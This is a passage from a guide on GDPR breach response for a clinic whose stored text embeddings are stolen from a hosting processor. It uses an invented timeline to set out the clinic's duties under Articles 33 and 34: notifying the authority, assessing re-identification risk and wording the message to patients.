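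A leak can also change the status of vectors that nobody stole. Suppose the clinic had used a private embedding model, and its tests had shown that group C's copy was anonymous because C could not query the model. If an intruder published the model, C could test patients' names against its vectors. The EDPB points out that such an incident can make people identifiable if their anonymity depended on a secret. The organisation that suffered the incident must then work out its role and whether Articles 33 and 34 apply. The clinic might therefore have to notify patients even though no patient file had left its systems. C would have to treat its copy as personal data or delete it.

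### The theft of host B's store

In this invented timeline, a thief uses a stolen access key to copy the store.

| Time | Hours since B told the clinic | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 23:00 | −58 | The thief downloads the vectors and record numbers |
| Monday, 20:00 | −13 | B notices the export |
| Tuesday, 09:00 | 0 | B tells the clinic, and the 72 hours begin |
| Tuesday, 13:00 | 4 | The clinic has replaced its keys and knows what the thief took |
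| Tuesday, 17:00 | 8 | The clinic sends the authority a first report |
| Wednesday, 09:00 | 24 | The clinic starts contacting patients |
| Friday, 09:00 | 72 | The deadline for the first report passes |

B must tell the clinic without undue delay, and under the EDPB's guidelines on breaches, a controller counts as aware once its processor has told it. B's thirteen-hour wait is hard to justify for an export of health data. The clinic should note when B discovered the export and why B waited, because the authority may ask.

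In the first four hours, the clinic replaces its access keys and asks B to preserve its logs. It has to find out whether the thief took metadata containing readable text, and whether the copied files contained vectors marked as deleted. If they did, the thief may have data about Ms Varga months after the clinic told her it was gone. A copy made through the normal interface would probably leave those vectors out, while a copy of B's disk would include them.

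By the afternoon, the clinic knows that the thief has 50,000 vectors of short notes with names and health details, made with a model that anyone can query. It should report the theft to the authority and tell the patients. It could test a sample first, but a failed attack would show only that one method had not worked. Training an inverter and running the quick search over all the notes would take about 73 hours on five GPUs. The thief could therefore finish around midnight on Tuesday, well before the 72 hours are up, and testing a guess about one patient would have taken minutes.

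Article 33 lets the clinic supply information about a breach in stages, so its first report can cover the type of data, the approximate numbers of notes and patients, the likely consequences and what the clinic has done so far. The number of people affected will include relatives and doctors named in the notes. If the clinic decides not to report a breach, it still has to document the facts and its reasons.

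The message to patients should avoid the words "anonymised" and "encrypted", and most patients won't know what "embedding" means. The clinic could write that someone has copied coded versions of appointment notes and may be able to work out names and reasons for appointments. The message should also warn patients about callers who mention a real appointment to win their trust, and give patients a number to ring. The clinic may be unable to directly contact people whose data it has erased, but Article 34 allows a public announcement if individual messages would take disproportionate effort.

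Switching embedding models or deleting the store at B will not affect the thief's copy. The clinic should still close the route the thief used before it uploads anything again.
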